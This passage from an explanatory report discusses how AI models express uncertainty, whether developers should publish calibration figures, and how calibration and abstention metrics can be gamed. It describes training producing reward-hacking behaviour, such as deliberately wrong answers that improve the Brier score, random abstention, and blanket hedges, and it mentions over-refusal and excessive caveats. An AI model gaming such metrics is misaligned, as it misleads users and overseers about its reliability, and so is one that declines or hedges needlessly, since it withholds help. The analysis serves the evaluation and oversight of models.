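Readers may have taken the unmarked parts as already checked, but the experiment didn't test this. It is also an imperfect test of Yona and colleagues' proposal, because some of the marks may have been in the wrong places. The shading came from token probabilities, which partly reflect the model's choice of words, while the other scores came from asking the model, and the researchers didn't select answers for the quality of these scores. The proposal could still work with accurate hedges on whole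 claims, but developers shouldn't assume that marking the doubtful part will make people check it.

### Numbers, words or visual marks?

Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. But in the experiment, percentages received the lowest trust ratings before the reveal, and simple labels the highest. The difference was small, and it doesn't make labels the better format, because half of the designs showed a wrong answer, which people would be mistaken to trust more. The format did not significantly affect how accurate the answers seemed.

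Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people commonly prefer words to numbers when communicating uncertainty, even though they interpret the words differently. Words also fit naturally into a conversation. An assistant could use both words and a number, and say what the number refers to, as in "The museum probably opens at ten (about a 70% chance that this is right)". This would remove some of the ambiguity found in the interviews, but a number in every sentence would quickly become tiresome.

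Visual warnings can be easy to ignore. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon saying that the information might be wrong did not reduce misplaced trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, but they may already have been more skeptical than the rest.

Sources can make checking easier. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment rated source icons combined with a sentence about confidence as most helpful for judging an answer. The interviewees wanted quotations from the sources next to the claims they supported, though one admitted they probably wouldn't read the quotations when in a rush.

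Trust ratings alone can't show which format is best, because a good format should lower trust in wrong answers and leave it high for right ones. Measuring which answers people check is more informative. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

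## Is it too early to press developers for calibrated assistants?

It is too early to demand that developers guarantee calibrated confidence in every conversation, because no published method achieves this and no test could show whether a developer had succeeded. But it is reasonable now to ask developers to publish how well calibrated their models are on questions with checkable answers, and to ask for tests that score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Whether to press for faithful hedging by default is less clear, because the methods work in small models but there is little evidence that they work in the leading assistants.

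### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers don't yet know how to make an assistant express uncertainty reliably in open-ended chat.
2. If people demand it anyway, developers will supply an imitation. They might attach a disclaimer to every reply, or tune a model to do well on one prominent test.
3. An imitation would be worse than nothing, because users would trust it and the pressure to solve the real problem would fade.
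4. So people should wait until the research is done before they press developers.

Yona and colleagues agree with some of this but draw a different conclusion. They call faithful hedging an "unbridged gap" and warn that a model may learn to copy the style of hedging without detecting its own uncertainty. But they think the problem is solvable in principle and want researchers to work on it now.

The argument also depends on the research getting done without pressure. If developers neglect calibration because nobody rewards them for it, people who wait for a solution may wait a long time.

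### How much is unsolved?

Calibration is still unsolved for chat as a whole. Much advice has no right answer to score a percentage against, automatic fact-checkers make mistakes on long answers, and some assistants change their answers under pressure while their average stated confidence hardly moves. But on short factual questions, training has brought small models' percentages close to their accuracy, and some commercial assistants already state useful percentages on some tests.

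None of this is a reason to delay asking developers for measurements. A developer can publish a model's calibration error even if the error is large, just as it can publish the model's low score on a mathematics exam.

A more specific objection is that results from small research models may not hold after a full commercial training run. Researchers have mostly tested calibration training on models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, often with little or no training afterward. A commercial assistant also has to learn coding, safety rules, tone and much else, and any of that training could undo the gains. Yona and colleagues list as an open problem how developers can train a model to be safe and follow instructions without erasing the uncertainty signals it had after pretraining.

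Some of the small-model results support this worry. Ordinary post-training often made stated confidence less informative. RLCR reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts across models, so a developer can't assume that its own model would lose only a little.

But commercial training doesn't always destroy useful confidence, as Claude Opus 4.6's results on ConfidenceBench show, whether or not Anthropic used a calibration method.

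The objection about scale is a good reason to be cautious about promises, but not to stop pressing developers. Outside researchers can't repeat a commercial training run, so more academic work on small models won't show whether calibration training works at commercial scale. A developer could find out for its own model by training two versions, one with calibration training and one without, and publishing the comparison. Asking for this is reasonable even if the method turns out to fail.

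### Would developers solve it without pressure?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame poor calibration more on neglect than on difficulty. "Training optimizes what we measure," they write, and developers generally don't measure calibration. Forethought, a research organization that wants AI to improve how the public decides what to trust, makes a similar argument from outside the field in *Design Sketches* (2025). It proposes regular public leaderboards that compare the major models on calibration, clarity, resistance to flattery and other "epistemic virtues". The leaderboards would give developers a training target, help customers choose, and counter companies' incentive to maximize the time people spend with a product.

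Forethought doesn't expect most people to look at such rankings. It would design them for journalists and others whose opinions carry weight. In response to the worry that the tests would be imperfect, it argues that a benchmark can be better than none even if it doesn't capture everything that matters.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI advice about the dangers of very rapid AI progress would need to be well calibrated and honest. Its author hopes that governments and other decision-makers will be able to consult AI about those dangers, but argues that developers would have an incentive to train away any concerns their models expressed about AI development. If that is right, developers shouldn't be the only ones to run the tests.

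Calibration might improve even if nobody presses developers for it. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, another Forethought essay, advises against working on problems that more computing power will solve anyway or that companies already have strong reasons to work on. Calibration partly fits both descriptions. Newer and larger models tended to do better on ConfidenceBench, so progress in general ability seems to help, but not dependably, since one of Google's newest models did worst.

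Developers also have some incentive to reduce confident errors. Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its overall index, and Anthropic tracks how often its models abstain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. So measuring abstention didn't stop the newer model from guessing more. The incentive to state an accurate percentage is weaker still, since few prominent tests require one.

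Some pressure also comes from customers. Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in February 2026 that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately" and that this makes them less useful. Tao would welcome tentative ideas from an AI if it marked them as tentative. The article adds that people can fully hand over a job only if they are certain the result will be right, so a company that wants to sell fully automatic work also has a reason to care about calibration.

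The trouble is that customers can't easily see which assistant is better calibrated. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in 20 answers, but its real accuracy at that level is 75%. A customer who checks all 20 will find five errors on average, when a calibrated assistant would make two. But the overconfident assistant has about a 41% chance of making four errors or fewer, which a calibrated one could easily do too. With $n$ questions and accuracy $a$, the margin of error (one standard error) for the measured accuracy is

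$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured accuracy rate is about 10 points with 20 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. With 1,000 questions, a 15-point gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy would be unmistakable. A developer or a testing organization can easily ask 1,000 questions with known answers, but hardly any customer will. Without published figures, a company that improves its model's calibration may gain few customers.

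### The call to publish calibration now

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that measures of calibration already exist but researchers and developers don't use them. For each question, every standard measure needs only a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The tests that developers already run on multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code supply the judgment, and a prompt can supply the confidence score, so reporting calibration would add one column to a table. Machine translation has had a suitable confidence signal for years from programs that estimate a translation's quality without seeing a correct version, but researchers rarely report how well those estimates match the quality of a system's output.

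To show how widely developers omit calibration figures, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reports cover dozens of tests of ability and safety, but the researchers found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI published such figures for GPT-4 in 2023 but stopped in later reports. The researchers call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

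Two more recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, suggest that little has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on hallucinations, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, but the section gives no calibration figures. The contents page of Anthropic's card lists tests of factual hallucination, honesty and bias toward the model's own work, but none of calibration. This is a sample of only two cards, and developers often publish new ones. Anthropic released another in November with Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the subject of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

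Anthropic is close to being able to publish calibration results on factual questions. It knows which answers were right, so it would only have to ask the model for a confidence percentage with each one. OpenAI's test would take more work because the replies are ordinary chat answers, which can contain many claims.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense agree that more research is needed on open-ended answers, but they say it should go on alongside reporting on simpler tasks instead of delaying it. This is the most direct reply to the argument for waiting, since it separates what developers can measure today from what they can't.

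Their proposal involves more than adding a column, though. They acknowledge that stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt and that no standard wording exists, so a published figure means little without the exact prompt and the rule for marking answers.

They also hope that peer reviewers will treat missing calibration figures as a flaw, like missing details about training. That could change academic papers, but companies don't need a reviewer's approval to publish a system card. If only one company published its figure and it was poor, that company might also look worse than a rival that published nothing. Their other suggestion, that major leaderboards add a calibration column, avoids both problems because anyone who can send a model questions can measure its stated confidence. ConfidenceBench compared 15 models this way.

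### How developers could game the targets

The fear that assistants will only imitate calibration is reasonable, because every simple measure of calibration rewards some useless behavior. A model can bring its expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score resists this trick, but it protects only against misstated confidence in a given answer, so a model could still improve its score by changing which answers it gives.

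Suppose an assistant gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence. Now suppose it deliberately answers half the questions wrong and states 0% confidence in those answers.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every question | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Gets half wrong on purpose | 30% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The second assistant is much worse, but its Brier score is half as large (lower is better) and its discrimination looks excellent. No developer would build such an assistant on purpose, but training can produce the same behavior, as it did when researchers rewarded a model only for a good Brier score. Publishing accuracy next to the calibration figures guards against this.

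Abstention has a similar loophole. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right could decline 30 of them at random. On average it would then give 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, making fewer errors without getting better at recognizing them. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience would fall from 100% to about 41%, though its net score would also fall, from 40 to 28. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on net score but only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know, so its developer and its rivals could each quote an accurate figure that suited them. Yona and colleagues want researchers to show how many right answers a model gives at each error rate, because a single figure can make extra caution look like progress.

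Blanket disclaimers are easy to detect. If an assistant adds "I may be wrong" to everything, its hedges can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so their AUROC is 0.5. Some measures of faithful hedging reward a constant tone of doubt, so developers shouldn't use those alone. Forethought would also deduct points for hedging that hides what the model is claiming. OpenAI already watches for a related fault, and reports in its card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

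Tuning to a single test is harder to prevent, and calibration learned on one kind of question can fail on another. Testers can keep their questions private, as the ConfidenceBench team does, and Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time. Developers can also write new tests after training ends, as OpenAI did for several of its alignment tests. Testers can also correct for known loopholes. Longer answers tend to score higher on one of OpenAI's health tests, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and doesn't give the models the details of this penalty.

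Early pressure could also lock in the wrong measure. Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more, and Yona and colleagues find even AUROC too crude. If a major leaderboard adopted a single figure, developers might spend years improving it while the others got worse. Developers could avoid choosing a measure by publishing, for every question, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Anyone could then calculate whichever measure they preferred, and the questions could stay secret.

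Whether imitated calibration is worse than none depends on who sees it. A flattering calibration figure in a system card may mislead a few specialists until someone repeats the test, but a badly calibrated "85% sure" in a chat window could lead a user to skip checking the answer. There is therefore a stronger argument for delaying confidence statements in chat than for delaying the publication of measurements.

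### Five demands compared

The table compares five things that people might ask of developers, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Demand | Available method | Strongest evidence | How to game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish calibration on short-answer tests | Ask for a percentage with every answer | ConfidenceBench measured 15 models from outside | Pick the most flattering wording or test | Very little computing, but possible embarrassment |
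| Score abstention above error | Deduct points for wrong answers | With a stated penalty, a safeguard that lowered GPT-5's accuracy raised its score | Decline more questions without better judgment | Some right answers withheld |
| Show confidence on request | Calibration training, or a second query about the finished answer | RLCR cut a small model's ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on familiar questions | Train on questions like those in the test | Usually little accuracy, though one model lost 7 points |
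| Hedge faithfully by default | Train the model to report its own consistency, then put the numbers into words | Two small models hedged more faithfully than GPT-5 | Sound half sure of everything | An extra rewriting step, and perhaps less satisfied users |
| Guarantee calibrated confidence in all chat | None | Sentence-level scores matched accuracy fairly well on three sets of factual topics | Say little, or keep claims vague | Unknown |

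Developers have no good reason to delay publishing their figures, since doing so requires no new capability and even an unflattering figure would be useful. There is also no good reason to delay scoring abstention above error, which is mostly a request to the people who design tests. This scoring would do harm if developers responded by making their assistants decline too often. Yona and colleagues found in a simulation that a strict limit on errors can force a model to withhold many right answers, so tests should penalize errors without setting such a limit.

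Whether assistants should show confidence on request is harder to decide. Most assistants will already give a percentage if a user asks, whether or not anyone has tested it, which is a reason to press developers to test it. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost exactly right when it judged portraits and far too high when it answered from evidence, so a good result on one task doesn't justify a percentage on every task. Developers could reasonably begin with short factual questions and explain what the number refers to.

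It would be too early to insist that every assistant hedge faithfully by default, but reasonable to insist on trials. The training has worked in models with about 8 billion parameters, but it doesn't get a model to warn users about mistakes it makes consistently. Nobody has shown that people who use a faithfully hedging assistant for weeks make better decisions, or that they keep using it. A developer could test this by giving the feature to some users and measuring how often they accept wrong answers.

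It is too early to demand a guarantee of calibrated confidence across all chat. One reason is that no method exists yet, though a demand can sometimes lead developers to find one. The bigger problem is that nobody could tell whether a developer had kept the promise. There is no agreed way to score the confidence in a piece of career advice, and automatic fact-checkers are unreliable even on the factual claims in long answers. A company could claim success by making its assistant sound suitably modest, and one that had solved more of the problem could not prove it. A narrower demand, for calibrated factual claims in long answers, could be verified by checking a random sample by hand.
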